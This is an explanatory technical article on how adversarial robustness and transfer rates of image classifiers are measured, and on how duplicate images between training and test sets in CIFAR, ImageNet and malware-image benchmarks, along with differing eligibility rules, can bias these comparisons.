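# Duplicate images and added cosine-similarity layers as sources of error in adversarial robustness comparisons

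## How adversarial robustness and transfer are measured

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Its adversarial robustness is the degree to which that label stays correct when somebody alters the picture slightly to cause a mistake. Researchers have studied such alterations to the inputs of neural networks since 2013, and *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, cites a count of more than 3,000 papers by 2021. Much of this literature compares how well models withstand attack, or how often attacks pass between different pairs of models. Whether such a comparison holds depends on what the researchers counted and which images they used.

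### Classifiers, budgets and attacks

In a typical neural classifier, a stack of layers turns the pixels $x$ into a vector $h(x)$, the embedding, and a final layer, the head, turns the embedding into one score per class, the logit. An ordinary linear head has a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each class $k$, and computes the logit as $z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) treat the embedding as the set of features that a linear classifier combines in a weighted sum.

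During training, the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives the true class $y$. The prediction depends only on which logit is largest, but the loss also depends on how large the logits are. Multiplying every logit by ten therefore changes the loss without changing any predictions.

Studies in this field often use three public image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, and 50,000 validation images that most studies use as a test set.

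An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, give the usual formal definition. If a classifier $f$ labels an image $x$ correctly, then $x+\delta$ is adversarial when $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$ and $\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A value of $\varepsilon$ has a clear meaning only if the norm used to measure $\delta$ is also stated.

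The most common measure of the size of an adversarial change is the largest change to any pixel value, written $\ell_\infty$. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published defences under one fixed procedure, allows 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Studies of transfer often allow more. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses 16/255 on ImageNet-type images, four times RobustBench's ImageNet limit.

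To find a perturbation, an attacker with full access to the model can follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, the list of numbers showing how the loss would respond to a small rise in each pixel value. Such an attack is a white-box attack. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

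$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L$ for the loss and $\alpha$ for the step size. Each step computes the gradient at the current image $x^t$, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ then moves any value outside the permitted set $S$ around the original image back to the edge of that set. For example, if a pixel value starts at 100, with a budget of 8 levels and a step size of 2, four steps with a positive sign raise it to 108. A fifth would raise it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108.

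The fast gradient sign method is a one-step version of PGD that makes a single move of size $\varepsilon$. Both attacks can be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the model must output a particular wrong label. Adversarial training uses the same methods as a defence. At each training step, it computes adversarial versions of the training images and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them.

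### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. In Croce and colleagues' strict definition, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute this exactly for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack and report the model's accuracy under that attack. The reported figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it.

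Accuracy under a particular attack can be a very loose upper bound on robust accuracy. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet network on adversarial examples from a one-step attack. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels, the network classified 74.5% of images correctly under that attack and 3.0% under the iterated version. Croce and colleagues use a stronger default, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break. Even so, one model's accuracy fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% when they ran one of the four attacks, which uses no gradients, with thirty restarts instead of one. Such a gap can be a symptom of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are uninformative, so gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples exist.

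### Transfer rate and its denominator

An adversarial example computed on one model often works on another, and Ilyas and colleagues explain this by predictive features that both models have learned. A transfer attack exploits the overlap: the attacker computes perturbations on a source model and tries them on a target model without using the target's gradients. The transfer rate is then a fraction:

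$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{\text{eligible adversarial examples that the target misclassifies}}{\text{eligible adversarial examples}}$$

The result depends on which images count as "eligible". Kurakin and colleagues distinguished a candidate adversarial image, meaning any output of an attack, from a misclassified one, and noted that misclassified ones are usually of interest only when the model classified the clean image correctly. With two models, there are more possible conditions for eligibility.

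In this invented example, an attacker perturbs 1,000 test images using one source model and tries them on two target models. Target A has a clean accuracy of 93%, and target B has 72%.

| Eligibility rule | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | 330/1,000 = 33.0% | 425/1,000 = 42.5% |
| Source and target both classify the clean image correctly | 252/900 = 28.0% | 140/700 = 20.0% |
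| Both classify the clean image correctly, and the attack fools the source | 240/600 = 40.0% | 135/450 = 30.0% |

Over all images, target B appears easier to fool than target A, but this is because B misclassified 280 of them before the attack, and nearly all of those are counted as successful attacks. When an attack counts only if the model classified the original image correctly, target A is easier to fool.

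The effect in the top row may also be present in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, who count misclassifications over all attacked images. This set must include failed attacks, since the one-step attack fools its own source model on only 49.2% of the images. A plain iterated attack from a ResNet-50 has a success rate of 39.7% against their adversarially trained target, about five times the 7.5% against an undefended vision transformer. But one of the strongest attacks in the same comparison raises the rate to 68.4% for the transformer and only to 47.6% for the defended network. Most of the 39.7% is therefore most likely images that the defended network would misclassify without any attack, though this is an inference from the pattern and Wang and colleagues do not report it.

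The bottom row follows Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, who define the transfer rate from source $F$ to target $G$ under an attack $A_F$ as a conditional probability:

$$P\left[\,G(A_F(x)) \neq y \;\mid\; F(x) = G(x) = y \text{ and } F(A_F(x)) \neq y\,\right]$$

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the same definition. *TRS* (2021) instead uses the joint probability that both models classify the clean image correctly and the adversarial one incorrectly. In the invented example, this gives 240/1,000 and 135/1,000 for the two targets. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues object that a joint figure also depends on both models' accuracy and the strength of the attack on the source. For example, if a weaker attack fooled the source on 300 images instead of 600, and target A still failed on 40% of them, the joint figure would fall from 24% to 12%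 while the conditional one stayed at 40%.

Papers define transfer metrics differently. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls the fooling rate $Q/P$ the most popular metric, where $P$ is the number of adversarial examples that fool the source and $Q$ is the number of those that also fool the target. Taken literally, this definition does not require the target to have classified the clean images correctly, so the target's clean errors can be counted as successful transfers. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023) reports both a transfer rate over a restricted set and a "transfer accuracy" over the whole validation set.

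Conditioning also means that the two targets in the bottom row face different images, 600 for one and 450 for the other, and the choice of images strongly affects the transfer rate. Katzir and Elovici took 1,000 test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, computed 100 adversarial examples from each on one network, and tried them all on 100 other networks that differed from it only in their random starting weights. The share of targets that an example fooled had an average standard deviation of 0.02 among examples made from the same image, compared with 0.18 over all examples. Examples made from some images transfer well and those made from others transfer badly, almost regardless of the perturbation, so a change in the mix of images will shift the transfer rate even if the models stay the same.

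One remedy is to test all targets on a common set of images that every model in the study classifies correctly. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses 5,000 such images from ImageNet, and Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, use 100 for their 48 models. However, the set then depends on which models are studied, because adding one weak classifier removes the images it misclassifies from every model's test.

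Whatever rule decides which images count, the transfer rate still depends on the attack. In *TREND* (2020), PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack each fooled one ResNet-18 source model on about 9,085 images. The PGD examples transferred in 89.9% of cases and the Carlini–Wagner examples in 3.9%. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for small perturbations, and the PGD perturbations were about eight times as large in Euclidean length.

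### Harder to fool, or different weaknesses

Researchers use transfer rates to support two quite different claims. One is about a single model: this target is harder to fool. The other is about a pair: these two models share weaknesses. A first-order approximation shows how they get tangled. If $\delta$ is the perturbation computed on the source, the target's loss changes by roughly

$$\nabla_x L_G \cdot \delta = \|\nabla_x L_G\| \, \|\delta\| \cos\varphi$$

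where $\varphi$ is the angle between the target's own gradient and the perturbation. The length of the gradient is a property of the target alone. The angle depends on how well the two models line up. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies both quantities, the size of the target's input gradients and the alignment of gradients between the models, as conditions for transfer. A low transfer rate can come from either, and the rate does not separate them.

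Showing that a model is harder to fool therefore requires attacking that model directly. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under white-box PGD and 64% under transfer attacks, so using only transfer attacks would have overestimated its robustness by 18 percentage points. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that a defended model may look robust to examples computed on the undefended original simply because different examples fool it.

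Networks can become more robust individually while the transfer rate between them rises. This happened when Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues lowered the Lipschitz constant of ResNet-18 networks, a bound on how fast a network's output can change with its input.

Claims that models share weaknesses need to account for how fragile the target model is. Maho and colleagues describe an attacker who computes perturbations on a robust source and tries them on a weak target. The success rate will be high, but only because fooling the robust source took large perturbations that would defeat any weaker model. Their score instead measures how far one must move along the source's perturbation direction before the target fails. It is scaled so that 1 means the transferred direction does as well as a white-box attack on the same target, and 0 means it does no better than an attack that only queries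 that target for labels. Without careful selection of the source, the average score was below zero. Raw success rates usually make transfer look much more effective, and the difference comes only from the choice of measure.

### Separate test data and confounds

All of these quantities are meant to describe behaviour on new images, so the test set must be separate from the training set. A large network can reach a low training loss partly by memorising the training images. The MNIST networks in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* classified every training image correctly but misclassified some test images, though fewer than 2%. If a test image was also in the training set, the model's result on it reflects memorisation as well as the ability to generalise. Leakage means that information about test images reaches a model during training. Kurakin and colleagues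 use "label leaking" differently, for an attack that leaves traces of the true label in the image it produces. They also state that ImageNet's validation set does not intersect its training set, but two sets with no files in common can still contain different files that show the same shot.

A confound is a second difference between the compared models that could account for the result. Clean accuracy was a confound in the invented table, because a reader of the top row might credit target A with a better defence when it only made fewer mistakes on clean images. Architecture can also be a confound. If one network has both a new training method and an extra layer before its output, a difference in transfer rate can't be attributed to either change alone until someone tests them separately.

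Two errors can distort comparisons of robustness and transfer. The first is testing on images that also appear, exactly or nearly, in the training data, so that the measured accuracy or transfer rate partly reflects this overlap. The second is adding an embedding layer or a cosine head to only one of the compared models, then attributing the resulting difference to something else. A cosine head computes each logit as the cosine of the angle between the embedding and a class vector, multiplied by a scale factor.

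## Duplicate images in the CIFAR test sets and other image benchmarks

Both CIFAR datasets come from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million small web pictures. Its makers entered roughly 75,000 nouns into several image search engines and kept the results. Many of the nouns behind CIFAR-10 are synonyms, such as "car", "auto" and "automobile", so one photograph could easily enter the collection twice, perhaps with a different crop or colour balance. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, describe how the CIFAR-10 team removed near-duplicates by looking for pairs of images with a small pixel-by-pixel distance. But shifting a picture by two pixels can make that distance large, so such a filter can miss copies. Some pairs ended up with one copy in the training set and the other in the test set.

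### Barz and Denzler's audit

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for these pairs in both CIFAR datasets. They trained a small convolutional network on the training images, took each image's embedding from the network's last pooling layer, and scaled every embedding to length 1. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1 with an angle $\theta$ between them,

$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta,$$

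so the training image at the smallest distance from a test image is also the one at the smallest angle. During training the network saw many randomly altered versions of each image, which encourages it to give a picture and its altered copy similar embeddings. That makes the search much better than a pixel distance at finding shifted or recoloured copies.

For each test image, Barz and Denzler kept only the nearest training image. A distance threshold would have caught most of the duplicates, but also many false matches, so one annotator went through the pairs by hand, closest first, and put each into one of four categories:

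- Exact duplicate: almost all pixels are approximately identical.
- Near-duplicate: both images come from the same camera shot, but with different processing, such as a colour shift or a change of scale.
- Very similar: the contents differ, but only a second glance shows it.
- Different: everything else.

The annotator stopped after labelling 20 pairs in a row as different. Nobody looked at the more distant pairs, so the counts are probably a little low.

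The audit found 286 CIFAR-10 test images and 891 CIFAR-100 test images with a duplicate in the training set, counting every category except "different". Most were near-duplicates, and CIFAR-10 had no exact duplicates. Barz and Denzler suspect that CIFAR-100 has more because its classes are narrower, and 500 different pictures of maple trees are harder to find than 5,000 different pictures of birds.

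They also found 39 duplicates within the CIFAR-10 test set and 104 within the CIFAR-100 test set. The abstract's well-known figures of 3.3% and 10% include these, although it describes the figures as the shares of test images with duplicates in the training set. Those shares are 2.86% and 8.91%.

ResNet-110, a 110-layer convolutional network, misclassified none of the CIFAR-10 duplicates and 2.9% of the CIFAR-100 duplicates, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% of the images in the full test sets. Barz and Denzler attribute the difference to memorisation. Some of it could also arise because photographs that many websites reuse tend to be typical and easy to classify, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

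### What changed on the duplicate-free test set

Barz and Denzler then built ciFAIR, a version of both test sets in which new pictures from Tiny Images replace the duplicates. They checked each candidate by eye against its three nearest neighbours in the existing data. They left the training sets unchanged so that existing models would remain usable, as they note in the journal version, *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2020). They trained six networks and measured each network's error on the old and new test sets.

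| Network | CIFAR-10 → ciFAIR-10 error | Rise in points | CIFAR-100 → ciFAIR-100 error | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91% → 6.43% | 0.52 | 27.82% → 31.34% | 3.52 |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26% → 5.77% | 0.51 | 26.05% → 29.24% | 3.19 |
| WRN-28-10 | 3.89% → 4.25% | 0.36 | 18.95% → 21.48% | 2.53 |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.90% → 4.20% | 0.30 | 18.62% → 21.02% | 2.40 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 3.56% → 3.95% | 0.39 | 18.38% → 20.84% | 2.46 |
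| PyramidNet | 3.58% → 4.00% | 0.42 | 17.05% → 19.38% | 2.33 |

The abstract reports these results as a drop in accuracy of 9% to 14% "relative to the original performance", but the percentages are relative rises in error. PyramidNet's error on CIFAR-100 rose by 2.33 percentage points, which is 13.7% of the original 17.05%. Its accuracy fell from 82.95% to 80.62%, a relative drop of 2.8%. On average, the six networks lost about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on CIFAR-100.

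The wording has misled other researchers. *Impact of Data Duplication on Deep Neural Network-Based Image Classifiers* (Aghabagherloo, Abadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a 9–14% drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than twenty times the measured change.

### Recht and colleagues' larger count

A year before this audit, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected a new CIFAR-10 test set of about 2,000 images for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* Common networks with an accuracy of about 93% on the original test set scored about 85% on the new one. Duplicates in the original were one possible reason for the drop. When the team looked for them, they found about 800, or 8% of the test set, nearly three times the 286 that Barz and Denzler found.

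Recht and colleagues looked at ten neighbours of every test image under each of two measures, pixel distance and a structural similarity score, whereas Barz and Denzler looked at one neighbour and stopped once they were no longer finding matches. Recht and colleagues also used a different criterion, counting any pair that showed the same object in the same pose, allowing for zoom, stretching, small shifts and changes of colour. This can include two separate photographs, which Barz and Denzler would count only if the difference was hard to spot. Neither team compared the two lists image by image, so nobody knows how much of the gap comes from the search and how much from the criterion.

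Even the larger count explains little of the eight-point drop. In their 2019 paper, Recht and colleagues treat the measured accuracy as a mixture of the accuracy on near-duplicates, $\text{acc}_{nd}$, and the accuracy on all other test images, $\text{acc}_{true}$:

$$\text{acc} = 0.92 \cdot \text{acc}_{true} + 0.08 \cdot \text{acc}_{nd}$$

Most classifiers scored between 99% and 100% on the near-duplicates. With $\text{acc} = 0.93$ and $\text{acc}_{nd} = 1$, this gives $\text{acc}_{true} = 0.85/0.92 \approx 0.924$, so the duplicates inflated the score by about 0.6 percentage points.

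For any share $p$ of duplicates, the same equation rearranges to

$$\text{acc} - \text{acc}_{true} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(\text{acc}_{nd} - \text{acc}).$$

The inflation depends on how common duplicates are and how much better the model does on them than on the whole test set. With the 2.86% share of duplicates that Barz and Denzler report, the inflation for the same 93% model is only 0.2 points. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, the inflation is about 2.3 points, because CIFAR-100 has more duplicates and the model has far more room to do better on them.

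The formula also shows that ciFAIR measures more than the effect of duplicates. Deleting the 286 duplicates from CIFAR-10 without replacing them would raise ResNet-110's error from 5.26% to 5.41%, but its error on ciFAIR-10 was 5.77%, so the rest of the increase must come from the replacement images. ResNet-110 made 526 errors on CIFAR-10 and 577 on ciFAIR-10, so it misclassified at least 51 of at most 325 new images, or about 16%. The replacements are evidently harder than the average CIFAR-10 image, perhaps because Barz and Denzler rejected candidates that closely resembled existing images. On CIFAR-100, deletion alone accounts for about 2.3 points of the 3.2-point increase.

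### Why the rankings barely moved

The six networks kept the same order on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, only WRN-28-10 and DenseNet-BC swapped places, and they had started 0.01 points apart, which is one test image out of 10,000. Recht and colleagues also saw few changes in rank on their new test set, even though every model's accuracy fell.

Duplicates alone rarely change a ranking, as the mixture equation shows. If two models score equally on the duplicates, removing these images multiplies the difference between the models' accuracies by $1/(1-p)$ and leaves the order unchanged. The order can change only if the leading model's advantage comes from the duplicates. If one model leads by half a point on CIFAR-10, with 2.86% duplicates, it would have to score more than 17 points higher than its rival on those images for their removal to reverse the order. Ordinary networks all score close to 100%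 on the duplicates, so a gap that large doesn't occur.

Two models that both recognise a clean duplicate perfectly may differ widely once an attack perturbs it. A stable ranking by clean accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a ranking by robust accuracy or transfer rate would also be stable.

### More duplicates in ciFAIR

The cleaned test sets still contain duplicates. *Watertight Data Splits* (Whitton, 2025), a research poster from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that a further 192 test images in ciFAIR-10 and 32 in ciFAIR-100 duplicate training images. According to the poster, these are increases of 68% and 4% over Barz and Denzler's counts, and CIFAR-10 has 482 known duplicates.

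Most of the newly found images were probably in CIFAR-10 from the start, since Barz and Denzler replaced only a few hundred pictures and checked each one. Whitton also defines near-duplicates broadly, as any pair with roughly the same information. This includes rotated copies, which Recht and colleagues excluded. The total of 482 lies between the two earlier counts, but all three measure slightly different things. By the mixture formula, 482 duplicates would inflate a 93% model's accuracy by less than 0.4 points.

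### Copies that lower accuracy

In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) found overlap between ImageNet's validation and training sets, which Kurakin and colleagues had taken to be separate. They searched 20 splits of seven image datasets for leakage, using embeddings from CLIP, an existing model trained to match pictures with captions. They called a pair of images identical if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was at least 0.98, and near-identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98. Of ImageNet's validation images, 1.58% had an identical match in the training set and another 1.78% had a near-identical one. They checked five datasets for overlap between their own splits and found it in all five.

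The leaked ImageNet images made a standard classifier look worse. ResNet-50 scored 80.37% on the full validation set but 30.16% on the 789 images with an identical match. For 778 of those images, the copy in the training set had a different label. A network that has memorised the copy gives the training label, which counts as a mistake. ResNet-50 correctly classified all 11 images whose labels agreed. In the formula above, $\text{acc}_{nd}$ is lower than $\text{acc}$, so the inflation is negative. Accuracy on the other images is 81.18%, which is 0.81 points higher than on the full set.

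Leakage can also come from a different dataset. Ramos and colleagues found 4.64% of ImageNet's test samples and 10.67% of those from the photo dataset OpenImages in LAION, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. They tested OpenCLIP, a model trained on LAION that classifies a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best. Its accuracy was 67.65% on 2,281 leaked ImageNet validation images and 54.84% on a random sample of the same size. The labels couldn't conflict in this case, because OpenCLIP had never trained on ImageNet's labels.

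Removing the leaked images lowered the overall score by only 0.64 points. However, a comparison between two models trained on different web collections could be off by a similar amount in either direction, because each collection contains different test images. The random sample controls for the size of the leaked group but does not show whether the leaked images are inherently easier.

### Leaked and clean images within one model

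Measuring the effect of a copy properly would mean comparing leaked and clean test images of equal difficulty without retraining anything. Larson and Leach (2026) come closest to this in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, which audits ten benchmarks. Security researchers turn malicious programs into greyscale images by treating each byte as the brightness of a pixel, then train image classifiers to recognise which family of malware each program belongs to. Variants of one program share much of their code, so duplicates are common. In MaleVis, one of the ten benchmarks, 50.6% of the images in the published test split had an exact or near copy in the training set.

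Larson and Leach compared a single trained model's accuracy on test images that had a near-duplicate in the training set (leaked images) with its accuracy on those that did not (clean images). Because both groups were tested on the same model, training-set size can't explain a difference. Families with many copies might also be easier to recognise, so they reweighted the clean images to match the mix of families among the leaked ones. After this adjustment, accuracy was lower on clean images than on leaked ones by 20.75 points on MalNet-Tiny, a set of Android programs, and by 32.94 points on MOTIF, a set of Windows malware. The difference was clear on five of the seven benchmarks they tested. Reweighting doesn't account for differences within families, so leaked images may still be easier to recognise than clean ones from the same family.

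They also kept one image from each group of near-duplicates, split the remaining images into training and test sets, and retrained. ResNet-50's accuracy on MalNet-Tiny fell from 78.73% to 70.28%, and the drops on the five affected benchmarks ranged from 3.7 to 10.5 points. Removing duplicates changes the mix of classes in the test set, which could lower accuracy by itself. In MaleVis, for example, the largest class grew from 12.9% to 29.4% of the test images. But a score that weights every class equally also fell on the same five benchmarks.

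A smaller training set could also explain lower accuracy. To control for this, the researchers first used a random training set of the same size as the deduplicated one. This doesn't isolate the effect of size, because a random set contains fewer distinct images and can contain copies of test images. They therefore kept the deduplicated test set fixed, removed every image that resembled a test image from the remaining pool, and drew two kinds of training set from that pool. One had a single image from each group of near-duplicates, and the other had random images together with their copies. At equal sizes, the sets with copies never gave significantly higher accuracy, and at full size they gave lower accuracy on three benchmarks, by 2.2 to 4.7 points.

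Training on the whole remaining pool, which had up to 2.3 times as many images but no new groups, gave accuracy within 1.3 points of the deduplicated result. The extra copies did not restore the lost accuracy, so the drop came from losing the test images that had a copy in the training set.

These effects won't be as large on CIFAR, where duplicates are far rarer. Even a high leakage rate doesn't guarantee a large effect. About 33% of the test images in Malimg, an older malware benchmark, have a near-duplicate in a typical random split, yet removing duplicates lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.49 points, with an uncertainty of 0.57. Its accuracy was already 99.61%, and by the mixture formula, duplicates could have inflated a score that high by at most 0.2 points.

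### What each detection method misses

All of these counts depend on how the researchers looked for duplicates. The main methods differ in what they compare.

| Method | Counts as a match | Typical misses |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Two files with identical bytes | The same picture stored in two different files |
| Pixel hash | Two images with identical pixels after decoding | A copy with even one changed pixel |
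| Perceptual hash | Two short fingerprints that differ in only a few bits | Rotated or heavily cropped copies |
| Embedding | Two vectors with a small angle between them | Altered copies that fall outside the threshold |

The number of duplicates found in MalNet-Tiny depends heavily on how they are detected. The dataset's creators had removed programs with repeated file hashes, and Larson and Leach confirmed that none remained. Yet 14.9% of the test images were pixel-for-pixel identical to a training image. Two Android packages can contain the same code but have different file hashes because their signing certificates differ, and the images show only the code. When near copies found with a perceptual hash were included, the share rose to 36.2%.

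A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of an image, here 64 bits long, that changes only slightly when the image does. Larson and Leach counted two images as a match if their fingerprints differed in at most four bits. On MOTIF, they could check the matches using a distance score between the underlying program files. The median score was 4 for pairs whose fingerprints differed in one to four bits, compared with 280 for other pairs from the same malware family, so the matches were mostly real copies.

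The threshold still affects the result. On MaleVis, removing duplicates lowered accuracy by 3.67 points when only images with identical fingerprints counted as duplicates, and by 7.34 points when the fingerprints could differ by up to eight bits. The fingerprint can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of images. For images that plot how often pairs of bytes occur together, 41.8% of image pairs with identical fingerprints had different family labels.

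Embeddings can be used to match a copy to its original after larger changes, though this depends on the network. Ramos and colleagues altered 5,000 photographs and tested whether the nearest embedding in a collection of 31,783 still belonged to the original. CLIP did well with cropping, resizing and horizontal flips. DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled pictures, did better than CLIP with changed colours but worse with cropping and geometric changes.

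Finding the right neighbour is easier than deciding that it is a copy. At the 0.95 threshold, Ramos and colleagues' method caught every unaltered photograph but only 16% of the altered ones. Some of the alterations were severe, such as inverted colours and large rotations, but their leakage rates probably still leave out many modified copies. They chose strict thresholds to avoid false matches.

False matches are still possible in a large dataset. The highest measured false-match rate was about 2 in 10 million pairs. Comparing 50,000 validation images with 1.28 million training images involves 64 billion pairs, so the same rate would produce about 13,000 false matches. The search flagged only 1,680 ImageNet images, so the true rate is probably much lower there, but the test on a small collection can't show how many of the 1,680 are wrong. ResNet-50's accuracy is better evidence. If the matches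 with conflicting labels were mostly false, it should have scored near its usual 80% on those images, but it scored about 30%.

With a looser standard of similarity, the count also includes pairs that Recht and colleagues would not have called duplicates. Ramos and colleagues' near-identical pairs, for example, often show the same person or object in different poses. Barz and Denzler used the embedding only to rank candidate pairs, and a person decided which were duplicates. This avoids relying on a threshold, but it is slow and depends on one person's judgement. Whitton tried to automate the decision with a Siamese network, which takes two images and estimates the probability that they are the same. Only 482 duplicates were known, so Whitton had to create 4,000 artificial ones for training.

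### Copies within the training set

Images duplicated only within the training set give a model no information about test images, so they don't make its test score misleading. They do get extra weight during training, which can change the model. Barz and Denzler did not search for these duplicates because they did not consider them critical for evaluating and comparing models.

To test the effect of duplicates, Aghabagherloo and colleagues added copies of randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images to the training set. They then trained one network normally and another adversarially, using PGD with an L2 perturbation budget of 0.5.

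| Added copies | Standard network, clean accuracy | Adversarially trained network, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.72% | 41.16% |
| 30% | 74.12% | 27.39% |
| 60% | 75.11% | 20.90% |

The copies slightly helped the standard network but badly hurt the adversarially trained one, and they did not improve its robust accuracy. Aghabagherloo and colleagues suggest that duplicates make adversarial training overly sensitive to particular perturbations of the repeated images. They base this on a formula that splits the expected error into several terms, but they did not measure those terms in the CIFAR-10 networks.

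The baselines are a reason for caution. The standard network's 70.72% is more than 20 points below every network in Barz and Denzler's comparison, so it was probably far from fully trained, and extra copies may have helped it just by adding training steps. In Larson and Leach's experiments, adding copies to a fixed set of distinct images changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points. The collapse of the adversarially trained network is harder to explain, because random copies only change how often each image appears. Until someone repeats the experiment with well-trained networks and an equal number of training steps, the collapse is weak evidence that adversarial training is unusually sensitive to duplicates.

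## Duplicates and shared training data in transfer experiments

Unlike a test of clean accuracy, a transfer experiment involves two models, so the effect of a duplicate depends on which model trained on the copy. It also depends on how each model responds to a perturbed version of an image from its own training set.

### Three kinds of overlap

A test image can have a copy in only the target model's training data, only the source model's, or both. If both models train on the official CIFAR training set, any copy in that set is in both models' training data. A copy can be in only one model's training data when the training sets differ, for example when one model starts from a network pretrained on web images, or when researchers split a dataset between a simulated attacker and defender.

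If only the target model trained on a copy of the attacked image, training has pushed its loss on that image close to zero, which usually means the correct logit is well above the others. A perturbation computed on the source model then has to close a larger gap, so the transfer rate could be lower on these images than on the rest.

Memorisation can also make a model more fragile. To label an unusual image correctly, a network may have to bend its decision boundary around that one point, and a small change to the image may then be enough to cross the boundary. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) tested the effect of close fitting on an artificial task, telling all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel.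 A ResNet-18 that fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier. Because the test images were new, the result shows that memorisation can make the whole model less robust, not that the memorised images are especially vulnerable.

Counting only correctly classified images can also raise the transfer rate on duplicates. ResNet-110 misclassified far fewer of the CIFAR-100 duplicates than of the other test images, so this eligibility rule excludes many difficult images without a copy but keeps most difficult duplicates. If difficult images are easier to attack, the duplicates could have a higher transfer rate even if the copy made each of them harder to fool.

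If only the source model trained on a copy of the attacked image, the copy can affect transfer only through the perturbation. An attack on a memorised image may exploit details of how the source fitted that image, and these details may not affect another model. Perturbations can be this specific to their source. Nakkiran constructed some that fooled their source, a ResNet-18, in 98.6% of cases and newly trained ResNet-18s in 0.8%. But a memorised image may also need a larger perturbation to fool the source. An attack that stops as soon as it succeeds would then change these images more, and larger changes tend to transfer better. An attack that always uses its full budget wouldn't have this effect.

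When both models trained on a copy, all these effects can occur together. Because both models have fitted the same image, their gradients may also be more similar on it than on other images. In the first-order approximation of the target's loss, more similar gradients would raise $\cos\varphi$, but a closely fitted image often has a small gradient, which lowers $\|\nabla_x L_G\|$, so the product can rise or fall.

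### How much duplicates can change a transfer rate

The size of the effect is easier to work out than its direction. The mixture formula for accuracy carries over to transfer, where $q$ is the duplicates' share of the eligible images. If the transfer rate is $T_{dup}$ on the duplicates and $T_{other}$ on the rest, the measured rate is

$$T = q\,T_{dup} + (1-q)\,T_{other}$$

Subtracting $T_{other}$ from both sides gives the bias:

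$$T - T_{other} = q\,(T_{dup} - T_{other})$$

The share $q$ is usually larger than the duplicates' share of the test set, $p$. If a fraction $e_{dup}$ of the duplicates and a fraction $e_{other}$ of the other images meet the eligibility rule, then

$$q = \frac{p\,e_{dup}}{p\,e_{dup} + (1-p)\,e_{other}}.$$

This is larger than $p$ whenever $e_{dup} > e_{other}$. Models classify most duplicates correctly, so counting only correctly classified images raises $q$. The ImageNet copies with conflicting labels are an exception, because the rule would remove most of them. Requiring the attack to fool the source as well could lower $q$ if duplicates are harder to attack. This hardly matters with an undefended source, since nearly every attack succeeds. For example, Nakkiran's ordinary PGD attack fooled its source in 99.6% of cases.

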